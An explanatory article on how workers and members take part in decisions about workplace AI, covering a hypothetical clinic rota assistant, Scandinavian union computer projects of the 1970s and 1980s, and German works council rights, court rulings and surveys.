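# Worker and member participation in decisions about AI inside organisations

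## What is decided, who can take part, and what participation is supposed to achieve

Worker and member participation in decisions about AI means that an organisation's workers or members help choose how it uses AI systems. The practice is older than today's systems, as Scandinavian trade unions were negotiating over workplace computers in the 1970s. It ranges from a staff meeting that a manager calls as a courtesy to a legal right to stop a system from going live. Researchers, unions and employers disagree about its effects. Some think it makes AI better for the people it affects, while others suspect that it mainly gets those people to accept AI.

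A hypothetical clinic with sixty staff buys an AI assistant to draft its weekly rotas. Until now the practice manager has spent most of every Thursday on them, using a spreadsheet and phone calls. The assistant reads leave requests, employment contracts and the appointment book, then proposes who works when. Before it can do so, somebody has to make many choices, which together make up the system's configuration.

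### The decisions, one by one

The clinic has to decide on the purpose first. It may want to free up the manager's Thursdays, spend less on agency nurses, or share weekend work more fairly. A rota that is good for one of these aims can be bad for another, and if nobody says which matters most, cost will probably take priority because it is the easiest to measure.

The clinic then chooses a vendor and model. The contract may determine whether staff data leaves the clinic, whether the clinic can alter the scheduling rules itself, and whether the supplier may replace the model without asking. Staff who join the discussion after the clinic signs may find that nobody there can change the setting they care about.

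The next decision is which data the assistant should use. Contracts and qualifications are essential. Sickness records are optional, and they would let the assistant keep people with frequent absences off the shifts that are hardest to cover. The manager might find that sensible, but a nurse with a chronic illness would lose the supplement she earns for working weekends.

The objective is the quantity the software maximises or minimises. Suppose it scores each draft rota by its cost in euros, plus a penalty *p* for every "late-early" (a late shift followed by an early one the next morning), and picks the draft with the lowest score. Draft A needs an agency nurse for €400 and has no late-earlies, so it scores 400. Draft B needs no agency nurse but has three late-earlies, so it scores 3*p*. If *p* is below about €133, the software picks draft B, and three people go home at ten at night and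 start again at seven. Above that, it picks draft A. Thresholds are simpler cut-offs, such as the minimum number of nurses on a shift, or how far a draft may depart from last week's rota before a person has to look at it.

Instructions describe in ordinary language how the assistant should behave, for example by not giving anyone two weekends in a row. Permissions set what it may do on its own. It could be limited to drafting the rota, or it could also publish it, approve swaps, book agency workers, or text a nurse at six in the morning to offer her a shift. The same software can affect the nurse very differently depending on these permissions.

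Someone must also decide who reviews the drafts, how long they get, and where staff can appeal. A reviewer can sign off on a decision while having very little control over it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The bankers among them had to explain loan refusals to customers when an automated system had made the decision. The researchers call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that the worker answers for an outcome the system controls. The practice manager could end up in the same position if she has five minutes to approve sixty people's shifts and then has to deal with a week of complaints about them.

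How the logs will be used is easy to overlook at the time of purchase. The assistant will record who asked for swaps, who turned down extra shifts and who was slow to reply, and that record could later turn up in an appraisal. *Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez, 2024) describes this possibility at two French hospitals. In one, the software could show how many patients each emergency doctor had seen and for how long. The department head thought the count was a poor measure of work and intended to oppose its use for rating performance for as long as he worked there. In the other, the general manager expected that the patient management tool might one day be used to evaluate doctors, once it worked reliably. Neither hospital was rating its doctors this way yet.

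The last decision is who can switch the assistant off, and on what evidence. The right to do so is of little use if the manager leaves and nobody else remembers how to build a rota by hand.

### Algorithmic management

The rota assistant is an instance of algorithmic management, meaning software that wholly or partly does a manager's tasks, such as assigning work, monitoring it or rating it. Such software need not contain AI, and many scheduling programs follow fixed rules. Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts*, argue that using algorithmic management always involves organisational choices as well as technology. They consider planning the hardest of the classic management functions to automate, because it means setting the goals and rules that the algorithm then follows. So people still make the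 choices the clinic faces, even where software does most of the daily managing.

The newest official figures are in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), published by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. According to the 2024 survey it draws on, a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees in the EU, allocates the tasks of 18% and determines the working hours of 10%. Employees under such systems report more job strain, and performance monitoring has the most consistent link with poorer health and well-being. These are associations, and demanding jobs may attract more monitoring.

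Other surveys give higher numbers. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 24% of EU workers get their rotas or shifts automatically, more than double Eurofound's figure for working hours. Perhaps some people who receive a rota through an app count it as automatic even when a manager wrote it. The OECD asked managers instead of workers, and counted any firm that had at least one of 15 kinds of tool. On that generous measure, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports adoption by 90% of firms in the United States, an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan.

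### Who takes part, and with how much power

Employees work under a contract that lets the employer direct them, so any say they have over an AI system has to come from the law, an agreement or the employer's goodwill. Members, by contrast, belong to the organisation that decides. Members of a cooperative own it and usually have one vote each, and members of a trade union choose the people who negotiate for them. Members of a volunteer community have no employer, write many of their own rules and can leave easily. One person can be both an employee and a member. A nurse at the clinic may also belong to a union, and if the clinic were a workers' cooperative, she would be one of its owners. Patients are usually neither employees nor members, although a badly staffed shift affects them too.

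Employees often act through representatives. A works council is a body elected by all employees of a workplace, with legal rights in relation to the employer. Unlike a works council, a trade union consists only of the workers who join it, and it may cover a whole industry. The forms of participation below are ordered roughly from those that give participants the least power to those that give them the most.

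| Form | What happens | If the clinic's staff object |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Management tells staff what it plans to do | Management can carry on |
| Consultation | The employer must inform and hear employees or their representatives | The employer may still decide alone |
| Co-design | Staff and developers work out the system together, for instance on trial rotas | It depends on what management promised beforehand |
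| Collective bargaining | A union negotiates with one or more employers towards an enforceable contract | The union can refuse to sign and, where the law allows, call a strike |
| Co-determination | The employer may not act until the employees' representatives agree or an arbitration body decides | The assistant stays off in the meantime |
| Member ownership | Members vote on the matter or elect the people who decide it | A majority of members can stop the purchase |

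EU law requires employers to inform and consult employees on many decisions about how work is organised. Co-determination is rarer, but German works councils have it over software that can monitor employees.

Co-design, also known as participatory design, fits the ranking badly. Nurses who spend a month testing trial rotas may influence far more detail than a union negotiator ever sees, but they have no power if the manager shelves their proposals. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates how far participants control a project from "what is on the table". Its scale of control runs from consulting participants, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. The paper reviews 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface,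 but only 8 let them comment on the type of model, the data features it used, its objective or its decision thresholds. None let them conclude that AI was the wrong solution. Research projects are not a sample of ordinary workplaces, but the same pattern is easy to imagine at the clinic, where nurses might choose how the rota looks on their phones while *p* stays at €100.

Unions have begun bargaining over AI, but their agreements may not cover how systems are set up. A Eurofound study cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) found that 20% of unions in European service industries reported a collective agreement that addressed AI, and another 42% were in talks or negotiations. *Participatory AI* (2025) finds the design of systems "largely absent" from collective agreements. Both findings can be true because an agreement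 can promise retraining or protect jobs without covering a system's objective, data or permissions.

### Two claims about what participation does

One claim is that participation improves the system. It could help produce a well-aligned deployment, in which the system serves the organisation's stated purpose and the legitimate interests of the people it affects. One reason is that people who do the work know things that managers and developers do not. Rani and colleagues describe a doctor at a private hospital in India who pointed out that patient records ought to distinguish oxygen levels measured with external oxygen from those measured without it, which helped the designers improve the software. Similarly, a receptionist at the clinic might know that Monday mornings are busier than the appointment book suggests, because patients walk in without booking. Participation could also let staff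 refuse some uses of the system. Their representatives might block the use of swap requests in appraisals, which local knowledge alone would not prevent if management wanted the ratings. Consultation can be enough to get the receptionist's correction made if a manager listens, but it may well fail to keep swap requests out of appraisals, because staff need power to refuse.

*Participatory AI* concludes from its own case studies that participation "produces better outcomes when it does occur". Its authors advocate participation, and examples chosen by advocates can show that better outcomes are possible, but not how common they are.

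The rival claim is that participation mainly makes people accept a decision that management has already taken. On this view, participation produces legitimacy, meaning that people accept the decision as rightfully made, whether or not it is good. Critics have long complained of consultations that were empty in this sense. Rani and her co-authors describe one at a private hospital in South Africa that was introducing a digital platform for patient care. Management ran the process, aimed it exclusively at winning over the surgeons, and did not consult trade unions or nursing councils. The researchers judge the consultation in their Indian and South African cases to have been largely a formality, even though the useful remark about oxygen levels came from one of those hospitals.

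Official advice tends not to separate the two claims. The OECD brief recommends consulting workers because consultation can reduce risks and increase acceptance of new technology. In its survey, managers at almost two-thirds of firms said their firm consults workers or their representatives about algorithmic management. That figure is consistent with both claims because it does not measure whether any firm changed anything as a result.

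Telling the claims apart requires comparing the configuration before and after people took part, and then looking at results. If the clinic's staff got *p* raised from €100 to €150, and over the next three months late-earlies fell by half while the number of unfilled shifts stayed the same, that would be evidence of improvement. If the clinic instead held four meetings and changed no settings, but the share of staff who call the rota fair rose from 45% to 70%, that would be evidence of legitimacy alone.

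A changed setting suggests that participants had influence, but it doesn't show that they used it well unless someone measures the outcome. The clinic might also have raised *p* anyway after two nurses resigned, so a comparison with a similar clinic that consulted nobody would be very useful. Unchanged settings can hide influence, because a manager who expects a veto may drop the sickness records before anyone sees the plan, and the veto then appears to have had no effect. Acceptance can also improve the rotas without any change to the configuration, since staff who trust the assistant may enter their availability more honestly. In that case the legitimacy claim would still describe what participation did, but saying that participation "mainly makes it acceptable" would be a weaker criticism than its proponents intend.

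Some defenders of participation think that including the people a system affects is right regardless of the results. Delgado and colleagues distinguish this view from instrumental reasons for participation, which include better systems and legitimacy for the designers. They trace the view to theories of participatory democracy, which tie it to a commitment to an equal society. Someone who holds it would want the nurses to have a say over the rota even if the number of late-earlies never fell. She would still have grounds to object to the four meetings if the manager had settled everything before the first one.

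## Norwegian and Swedish unions and workplace computers, 1970s and 1980s

In the late 1960s, Norwegian factories were installing numerically controlled machines, which cut and shape metal by following coded instructions. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union's workplace branches, called clubs, asked the national office for help, but it was as unsure about the technology as they were. The union's 1970 congress resolved to resist systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". Where managers would not cooperate, the union would carry out its own studies and demand that the company consider them.

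### From reports to action

Kristen Nygaard, research director of the Norwegian Computing Center and co-designer of the programming language Simula, had been lecturing to trade unionists since 1967. He did not want tools like his own to benefit only owners and employers, and he suggested that the union apply for public research money. Elgsaas and Hegna (2009), in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions*, report that the committee handling the application met on the premises of the engineering employers' organisation, which tried to move the project to a technical university whose researchers it was more comfortable with. The union's leaders refused, and work began at Nygaard's centre in January 1971. Elgsaas and Hegna write as insiders, since Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee. In *The Trade Unions* (1975), Nygaard and Olav Terje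 Bergo, his collaborator on the project, call it the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without employers.

Under the first, conventional plan, two researchers and two union staff would study a few computer-based planning systems and draw up demands, while clubs at four companies acted as reference groups. Nygaard soon noticed that the clubs' representatives could see little use for this in their own work, and he feared that the reports would go unread. Ehn, who worked on the later Swedish projects, explains in *Scandinavian Design* (1992) that the plan copied the way consultants work for managers, who already have clear goals and know how to use the findings. Unions had barely discussed what they wanted from a planning system.

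In the autumn of 1971 the steering committee therefore redefined a result as any action by the union, nationally or locally, that aimed to give members more influence over data processing and control tools at work. Reports counted only if they led to such action. The clubs would choose the problems and the researchers would assist them.

The researchers wrote a textbook on planning and data processing, and from the summer of 1972 the clubs used it in their own investigations. Groups of workers met at least twice a week for two or three hours and did homework in between. They started from problems that everyone on the shop floor knew, then looked for the technical knowledge they needed. The club at Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk evaluated a new control system. The club at NEBB in Oslo examined control systems together with working conditions and the firm's organisation. The club at the Øglænd bicycle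 factory assessed the plans for a new production building, and the one at Hydraulikk in Brattvåg wrote an action programme on company policy. The project ended in spring 1973, and about 120 people helped produce its eight reports.

The new definition made it harder for researchers to count an unread report as a success. But an action could still count even if management changed nothing, because it only had to be intended to increase influence.

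### What a data agreement required

The project's clearest result was a new kind of contract, the data agreement. In 1974 the company Viking-Askim wanted a computer system to control its tyre production, and the local union club asked Nygaard to help in its talks with management. The talks led to what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, which gave employees the right to be informed about such systems and to take part in designing, introducing and using them. The national federations of unions and employers signed a central agreement in April 1975, and many local agreements followed.

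The central agreement obliged management to inform shop stewards, the union's elected representatives at the workplace, before it put its decisions into effect and early enough for them to respond. The information had to be in language that non-specialists could follow. Stewards had a right to all documentation on the hardware and software that the agreement covered, and to learn how computer systems affect employees more generally. The agreement also created the role of data steward, a workers' representative who could build up enough knowledge to question the employer's experts.

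At the clinic with the rota assistant, such an agreement would let a data steward read the system's documentation before the assistant went live. If the documentation gave the penalty for a late shift followed by an early one, she could argue for a higher figure, but the manager could listen and still leave it at €100. The passages Ehn quotes from the agreement provide for consultation and strong rights to information, but leave the final decision with management.

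Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977 placed similar duties on every enterprise, covering all planning and control systems, computerised or not. Employers had to keep workers informed about these systems, train them, and let them take part in the design. Elgsaas and Hegna describe this provision as a direct result of the metalworkers' project, helped by the union federation's close ties to the governing Labour Party. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) instead traces the Act to an earlier programme that unions and employers ran jointly. Both may have contributed, so the project was probably only one cause.

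### DEMOS and the locomotive repair shop

Sweden passed a broader law, in force from January 1977, that required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production. Prime Minister Olof Palme called it the country's greatest reform since universal suffrage. The employer could still decide alone if the talks failed, although English-language writers often call the law the Codetermination Act. Ehn reports considerable disappointment among union members who had expected more.

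He took part in DEMOS, a project that began in 1975 and brought researchers together with unions at four Swedish workplaces. One was a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, where the state railways planned to introduce a system called ISA-KLAR. It broke each repair into tiny steps, each with a set time: fetch tools A and B, go to the carriage, crawl into position, remove the cotter pin, remove the washer and bolt, then repeat for the next bolt.

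Management gave the union at least one seat on each of its project groups. After two years the union was unhappy with how little information and influence these seats had brought, and in March 1976 it formed its own investigation group of 14 people. It first asked the DEMOS researchers only to check the timings. Through discussion, the union and the researchers came to think that the system's threat to repairers' skills mattered much more. Correcting the timings would have made the data more accurate without changing the system's purpose.

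The union's investigators found that repairers wasted a lot of time searching for tools and spare parts. The union wanted management to fix this before anyone discussed timing people by computer. But management's groups never put work planning on their agenda, and Ehn calls the union's chance of influencing planning through them "more or less illusory". The union then demanded a halt to ISA-KLAR until the two sides had an agreement, and its national organisation backed the demand. Management officially accepted, and set up two planning groups in which repair workers did most of the design. They proposed that every repairer should learn the whole job and that teams should plan their own work.

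The DEMOS researchers did not evaluate the long-term effects. Ehn cites a 1988 report on the state railways that credits the union's outlook, the collective agreement and a real dialogue with management. The report also mentions that the shop had a new managing director whose idea of efficient work largely matched the union's. With a less sympathetic director, the same agreement might have achieved much less.

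### UTOPIA

Unions that bargained over a finished system often found that its design left them little room to negotiate. The 1980 research programme for UTOPIA, quoted in Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011), describes existing technology as increasingly "an insurmountable barrier" to union demands for good work. The clinic's staff would face the same barrier if the vendor had hard-coded the penalty in its software.

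UTOPIA, which started in 1981, was an attempt to design the technology itself. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union began it with researchers in Sweden and Denmark, and Swedish public bodies provided most of the money. Computers were taking over newspaper page make-up and image processing, and many graphic workers feared for their jobs. The project aimed to build software tools that would extend the skills of people who already knew the craft.

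The researchers began with diagrams of information flows, but these were too abstract for the graphic workers to discuss usefully. They made better progress with mock-ups, which are cheap models of future equipment. The team used a cardboard box as a laser printer, a piece of wood as a mouse, and paper drawings or projected slides as the screen. The workers then went through page make-up step by step on these mock-ups. They could demonstrate what they knew without putting it all into words, and could notice a missing function when they reached for it. The team also had waxed cards for trying out different ways to organise the work.

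The graphic workers and researchers in UTOPIA wrote a requirements specification, and the state-owned supplier Liber based its Text and Image Processing System, TIPS, mainly on it. Unions also used the published requirements in local bargaining. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues (2000) report in *Co-operative Design* that the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet used a pilot of the image system in real production. But Liber ran short of capital before finishing a commercial product, and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that the application was "never taken into use", which is true of the finished product but not of the pilot.

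Ehn blames the failure on a shortage of money and technical competence in small countries rather than on the design method. That is plausible, but the project never tested whether ordinary newspapers would pay for the result. It also had unusually friendly partners. Aftonbladet was a Social Democratic paper, and the staff of another partner, the Danish paper Information, owned it. Lundin thinks UTOPIA would probably not have happened without this network of public and labour-movement organisations.

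Bjerknes and Bratteteig make the more basic objection that UTOPIA supported graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men. Newspapers also employed women as typists to key in articles that journalists had written on typewriters, and their jobs would disappear once journalists had computers. One UTOPIA report discussed whether the typists could take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig find little sign of this in the work agreements that the project approved. Those running the project with the graphic workers' union had little incentive to put the typists' jobs first.

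### What the projects achieved

The agreements, the data stewards and the laws are well documented, but the evidence of their effects on working life is mostly testimony, much of it from participants. Elgsaas and Hegna conclude that Norway introduced computers largely without conflict in the 1970s and 1980s, and give much of the credit to the unions and the 1977 Act. They do not support this with a count of disputes or a comparison with workplaces where unions were less involved. Even if they are right, a lack of conflict could mean either that the systems were good or that workers had accepted them.

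Some of UTOPIA's own members are less positive. Bødker and colleagues write of the early 1980s that unions learned a great deal about technology and helped to change laws and agreements, but that productivity did not improve and the work "did not really become more 'rewarding'". They add that by 2000 production had changed in the direction workers had proposed two decades earlier, even though unions were weaker, because top management now supported the change. This is also testimony, but it suggests that strong unions could win rights but could not reorganise work against management's wishes.

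The outside critics Kraft and Bansler (1994) went further, concluding in *The Collective Resource Approach* that workers and unions had not accepted the researchers' approach and that it had no major effect on daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces. Morten Kyng, who had worked on UTOPIA, published a response, and Bansler and Kraft (1994) replied to it in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order*.

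The most encouraging sign is a 1990 observation, cited by Lundin, that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupation to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. UTOPIA's software is unlikely to explain this, since it never became a finished product. The project's published requirements may have helped in negotiations, but Swedish graphic workers also had strong unions and favourable laws, and the observation does not show how much each of these contributed.

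Participants and critics agree more about the conditions for success. Ehn's main lesson is that a local union needs to investigate separately from management, with help from outside experts. Bjerknes and Bratteteig attribute the metalworkers' success to the combination of local action with a national strategy. Success also depends on people using their legal rights. A study by the Norwegian research institute Fafo, summarised by Eurofound in 2016, found that local unions and managers did not use many of the tools available in their agreements and in the law. The study dealt with workplace cooperation in general, not with software.

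Unions also influenced products from outside the workplace. The Swedish white-collar confederation TCO began certifying computer screens and other equipment, and buyers came to look for its label. By 2000, according to Bødker and colleagues, more than 100 million people were using equipment that carried it. Swedish unions also helped to set up an award for good workplace software. The first winner was a scheduling program at a hospital emergency department in Falun, where nurses said it gave them "much more freedom". Certification can reach far more workplaces than a local union club can, but it works best for requirements that are the same everywhere, and what makes a rota fair may differ between workplaces.

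The union projects gave rise to participatory design, which advocates of participatory AI now take as their model. Bjørn-Andersen and Hedberg had already given three reasons for it in 1977: better knowledge for designers, less resistance to change, and more democracy at work. The researchers' interests shifted over time. Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue that later projects concentrated on useful products and design techniques and neglected politics. Bødker and her co-authors largely agree, writing that they had become "more of designers than of politicians". One of their later projects helped three Danish companies, including Bang & Olufsen, improve their usability testing.

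The techniques were easier to adopt elsewhere than the agreements, since any company could build a mock-up without recognising a union. Bjerknes and Bratteteig warn that if an organisation is unwilling to adopt what users propose, participatory design becomes "a nice experiment for those who participated". A nurse who works with a cardboard model of the rota screen may make the screen much easier to read, but this does not give her the right to see the system's documentation, a right Norwegian shop stewards had in 1975.

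## German works councils: a legal veto and how it is used

Since 1972 Germany's Works Constitution Act has given works councils co-determination, in effect a veto, over technology that can monitor staff. Norway's shop stewards lacked this right. In 2021 the German parliament added three references to artificial intelligence to the Act, but the provision on monitoring technology does not mention AI.

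All of this applies only if employees elect a council. They may elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, but many small workplaces have never held an election. The clinic with sixty staff could have a five-member council.

### From the purchase plan to the conciliation board

If the clinic were in Germany, its council would have rights while the practice manager was still comparing products. Section 90 obliges an employer to inform the council in good time about planned working methods, expressly including the use of AI. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview for employers, interprets this as requiring comprehensive information about the system's functions, purpose and effects on employees before the employer finalises its decision. The manager would also have to discuss those effects with the council early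 enough for its suggestions to influence the plan. The council could argue for a product whose scheduling rules the clinic can change itself, but she could still buy another one because these rights are only consultative.

A works council of five nurses and receptionists may struggle to judge a vendor's technical documents. Section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act lets the council call in an outside expert at the employer's expense. On most subjects the council has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council must assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer must still agree on the person and the fee. An expert might notice that an AI assistant records how many minutes each nurse takes to answer a text message, which the vendor's brochure may leave out.

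Section 95 requires the employer to get the council's agreement to guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, and subsection 2a clarifies that this applies even when AI helps to draw them up. The rota assistant would probably fall outside the section, because giving someone a Saturday shift is not hiring, transferring or dismissing them, but software that ranked nurses for redundancy would be covered. Covington says a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot, which summarises documents and drafts text, would typically not trigger section 95 by itself.

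Section 87(1) no. 6, which refers to technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, gives the council its veto over the rota assistant. The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest employment court, has long read this as any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 it applied the rule even to attendance records in an Excel spreadsheet. The assistant stores who turns down extra shifts, so it would almost certainly qualify. The council could withhold its agreement until the clinic promised to delete response times after a week and to keep swap requests out of appraisals.

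This right is about monitoring, so it gives the council little influence over the penalty for a late shift followed by an early one. The council would instead rely on section 87(1) no. 2, which gives it co-determination over when daily work starts and ends. German councils had a say over rotas long before software drafted them. If the clinic bought a system that wrote letters to patients, the council would have much less influence over the system's objective, because working hours would not be at stake.

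When talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on a neutral chair or the labour court appoints one. The chair votes only in a second round, held if the first produces no majority. The employer pays for the proceedings. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement, so the veto is temporary. If the chair sides with the manager, the clinic can switch the assistant on over the council's objections.

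Even a council that expects to lose has some bargaining power, because the board takes time. A manager who wants the assistant running before the summer holidays may give up the response times rather than wait for a board that would have let her keep them. Covington warns employers that if they go ahead alone, a labour court may stop a rollout or suspend a system already in use, and may find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it.

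### ChatGPT on private accounts

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court had to decide whether the veto extended to ChatGPT. A manufacturer had published guidelines for using the chatbot at work. Staff were to use it in a web browser, through their private accounts. The court refused the group works council's request for an interim order requiring the company to block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines.

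The court accepted that the chatbot's provider might record what employees typed, but the employer had no access to the private accounts and so could not use them to monitor anyone. The browser also kept records, but the company already had a works agreement on browsers. The works council also relied on section 87(1) no. 1, which gives it co-determination over rules of conduct in the workplace. The court replied that the guidelines dealt with how employees do their work, and German law leaves such instructions to the employer.

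Other courts need not follow the Hamburg decision, which a first-instance court made in urgent proceedings. Six months later the Federal Labour Court held that headsets that let supervisors in a shop listen to conversations among staff required co-determination, even though nobody recorded the conversations. The two decisions are compatible, since the supervisors could hear their staff while the Hamburg employer could not read its employees' chats.

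*IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, an article by another law firm, CMS, notes that the highest court has not yet ruled on many questions about the reach of section 87(1) no. 6. It gives Copilot, which can write the minutes of a video meeting, as an example of the new AI products. The Hamburg reasoning would be hard to apply to Copilot, because an employer that provides the accounts can usually see records of how people use them.

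Private accounts are fairly common. The DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a newsletter from Germany's trade union confederation, reports an official survey of about 9,800 employees in 2024, of whom 62% used AI at work. Among those whose use had grown over the previous five years, only 49% said their employer had officially introduced the most important application. The Hamburg ruling gives an employer who wants to avoid negotiations a reason to leave things that way. The clinic would then have no log of its nurses' questions to ChatGPT, but also little control over any patient data they pasted in. A briefing by Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that advises employers, strongly recommends rules on employees' use of AI, because a company that permits it may run into copyright problems.

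### IG Metall's agreement with its own staff

IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, has about two million members and employs some 2,500 staff, who have their own central works council. A case study in the magazine Neue Narrative, *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat*, describes how the union reached its first works agreement on AI.

Some staff started using ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022, without knowing what the union allowed. In March 2023 the data protection department advised them not to enter personal data. Agnieszka Payerl, who trains staff in digital collaboration and formally belongs to the employer's side, took this as implicit permission. She thought it was too early for an agreement, so she emailed a few colleagues and offered them a workshop. Within six months 230 people had attended. Participants hoped that AI would reduce their workload, while the central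 works council feared that any hours saved would lead to dismissals.

The agreement that followed permits only one AI tool, Microsoft Copilot. IG Metall already kept data in Microsoft's cloud, and the same compliance rules apply to Copilot. This provision settles which vendor to use and much of how data is handled. It also moves staff away from private accounts like those in the Hamburg case, so section 87(1) no. 6 can apply to their use of AI.

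Another provision protects employees from being monitored through their use of AI. Copilot's administration pages can show how often individual people use it, so without the provision a manager could ask why one colleague rarely uses the tool and another needs it for every email. Such monitoring is the core subject of section 87(1) no. 6. If the union's management had refused the protection, the works council could have taken the matter to a conciliation board.

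The agreement also seeks to reassure employees that handing tasks to Copilot will not lead to their own redundancy. The council probably could not have forced the employer to make this promise. Under section 92a, a council can propose ways to protect jobs, but the employer only has to discuss them. A trade union would find it embarrassing to refuse such a promise to its own staff, but other employers may well refuse or ask for something in return.

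Finally, the agreement and the workshops gave staff official occasions to talk about how they use AI. This matters because staff who hide their use of a tool are unlikely to report its mistakes, and Payerl recalls that using a chatbot at first seemed slightly disreputable, as if people were gaining an unfair advantage.

The two sides disagreed about how much to regulate. Some on the works council wanted tighter limits and rules for every possible case. Payerl argued for a rough framework because nobody yet knew enough about where the union would use AI. Her approach avoids rules that soon become obsolete, but it leaves later decisions about particular uses to whoever has the most influence at the time.

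Participation clearly affected the configuration in this case, since the agreement restricts the tools and the use of the logs. The evidence on results is much weaker, because the case study gives no figures on workload or on service to the union's members, and its main source is the person who ran the process.

Councils elsewhere can start from templates. Ranft and Wannöffel's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* is a model agreement with commentary, and Bitkom, the digital industry's association, has published a guide called *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026). In a guide to framework agreements, IG Metall tells works councils that AI must not discriminate when employers select staff and must not monitor performance or behaviour. These are mostly protections against harm, so a council that also wants the clinic's assistant to produce better rotas has to add its own demands.

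### What works councils report

The best evidence on how councils use their rights comes from two rounds of telephone interviews. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 385 German firms in 2024 and 440 in 2025 for the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research centre. They interviewed a manager at every firm and a works council member, usually the chair, at 224 firms in 2024 and 233 in 2025. All the firms had a works council and at least 50 employees. The researchers deliberately favoured larger firms and industries where AI is likely to be useful, so the sample does not represent German workplaces in general.

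In 2025, 62% of these firms had at least one AI application in regular operation, up from 50% the year before, and another 12% were running pilots. Part of the increase may come from changes in the sample. The share using or piloting AI in human resources, for example, rose from 18% to 25% overall, but only from 16% to 17% among the 160 firms that took part in both years.

About half of the councils described a cooperative relationship with management. In the other half of the firms, councils had to fight repeatedly for rights that the law already gave them, and the two sides argued over the length of pilots, outside experts, performance monitoring and data handling. In 2025, 53% of councils were involved in introducing new technology and 44% in monitoring its use, but only 35% in planning it. Firms also involved employees themselves more often in introducing technology (49%) than in planning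 it (32%). None of these shares changed significantly between the two years.

The low figure for planning matters because employers make key design decisions at that stage, as Krzywdzinski and Wotschack note. Councils also have weaker legal rights then, since the employer mainly has to inform and consult them, and the veto over monitoring applies to the system's introduction and use.

Councils became better prepared during the year, though from a low starting point.

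| Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with a specific agreement on AI | 4 | 31 |
| Councils that used the right to an outside expert | 16% | 17% |
| Councils that disagreed with management over what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
| Council members with enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Council members with enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
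| Councils that had done nothing to build up knowledge of AI | 70% | 51% |
| Managers who saw high acceptance of AI among employees | 15% | 25% |
| Council members who saw high acceptance of AI among employees | 28% | 40% |

The jump in AI agreements is real, because it also appears among the firms that took part twice, where the number rose from 2 to 12. Still, only 31 of the 233 firms whose councils gave interviews, about 13%, had one. Another survey suggests that agreements are more common. According to the DGB, a third of roughly 10,000 employees in chemicals, energy and related industries said their company had a works agreement on AI. These employees may be counting general IT agreements, which many firms have and which can also cover AI.

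Use of the right to an expert has hardly spread, even though the employer pays. One reason may be that the special rule on experts applies only to AI, and people increasingly disagree about what counts as AI. A manager who calls the rota assistant ordinary scheduling software can make the council prove that it needs an expert. The label does not affect the council's rights under section 87(1) no. 6, which covers any technology capable of monitoring employees.

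Managers and council members largely agreed about AI's effect on jobs. Most expected no change, and about a third expected a slight decline. Council members were somewhat more worried that AI would reduce employees' freedom to make decisions and make individual performance more visible. Fewer of them saw higher productivity (62%, compared with 76% of managers).

Of the managers who saw such gains, 82% said their firms used them to improve products and reduce errors, 70% to reduce overtime, 47% to make work less intense and 40% to reduce staff. Every firm in the survey had a works council, so there is no comparison group for judging whether the councils contributed to the reduction in overtime.

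The survey finding most quoted in the debate about participation is that employees accept AI more readily where the works council is involved. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack name greater acceptance as a benefit of cooperative co-determination, but their evidence is a correlation. Firms where management and staff already trust each other may both involve the council more and find it easier to introduce software. Managers may also be more willing to involve the council when they know employees like the tool. The survey did not interview ordinary employees, so it measured acceptance only as management or the council perceived it.

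Acceptance rose clearly between 2024 and 2025 while the involvement of councils and employees stayed about the same, which is a further reason for caution. Something else must explain most of the rise, and Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest employees' growing personal experience with AI. Even if involvement does increase acceptance, that would support only the claim about legitimacy, because the survey did not examine whether firms with cooperative councils had configured their systems better.

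Union surveys of employees and works councils are less positive. In a survey of more than 13,000 people in the information and communications industry, reported by the DGB, only 5% said they had substantial influence over how AI was introduced at their workplace, and 53% said AI increased monitoring of their work. Of the works councils surveyed in IG Metall's industries, 73% saw AI making work easier, but 32% saw more monitoring and outside control. People with grievances may be more likely to answer a union's questionnaire. But even an active works council does not give each employee much personal influence, which may also help explain the 5%. At the clinic, for example, five colleagues would exercise co-determination on behalf of most of the nurses.

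### Too slow for employers, too late for unions

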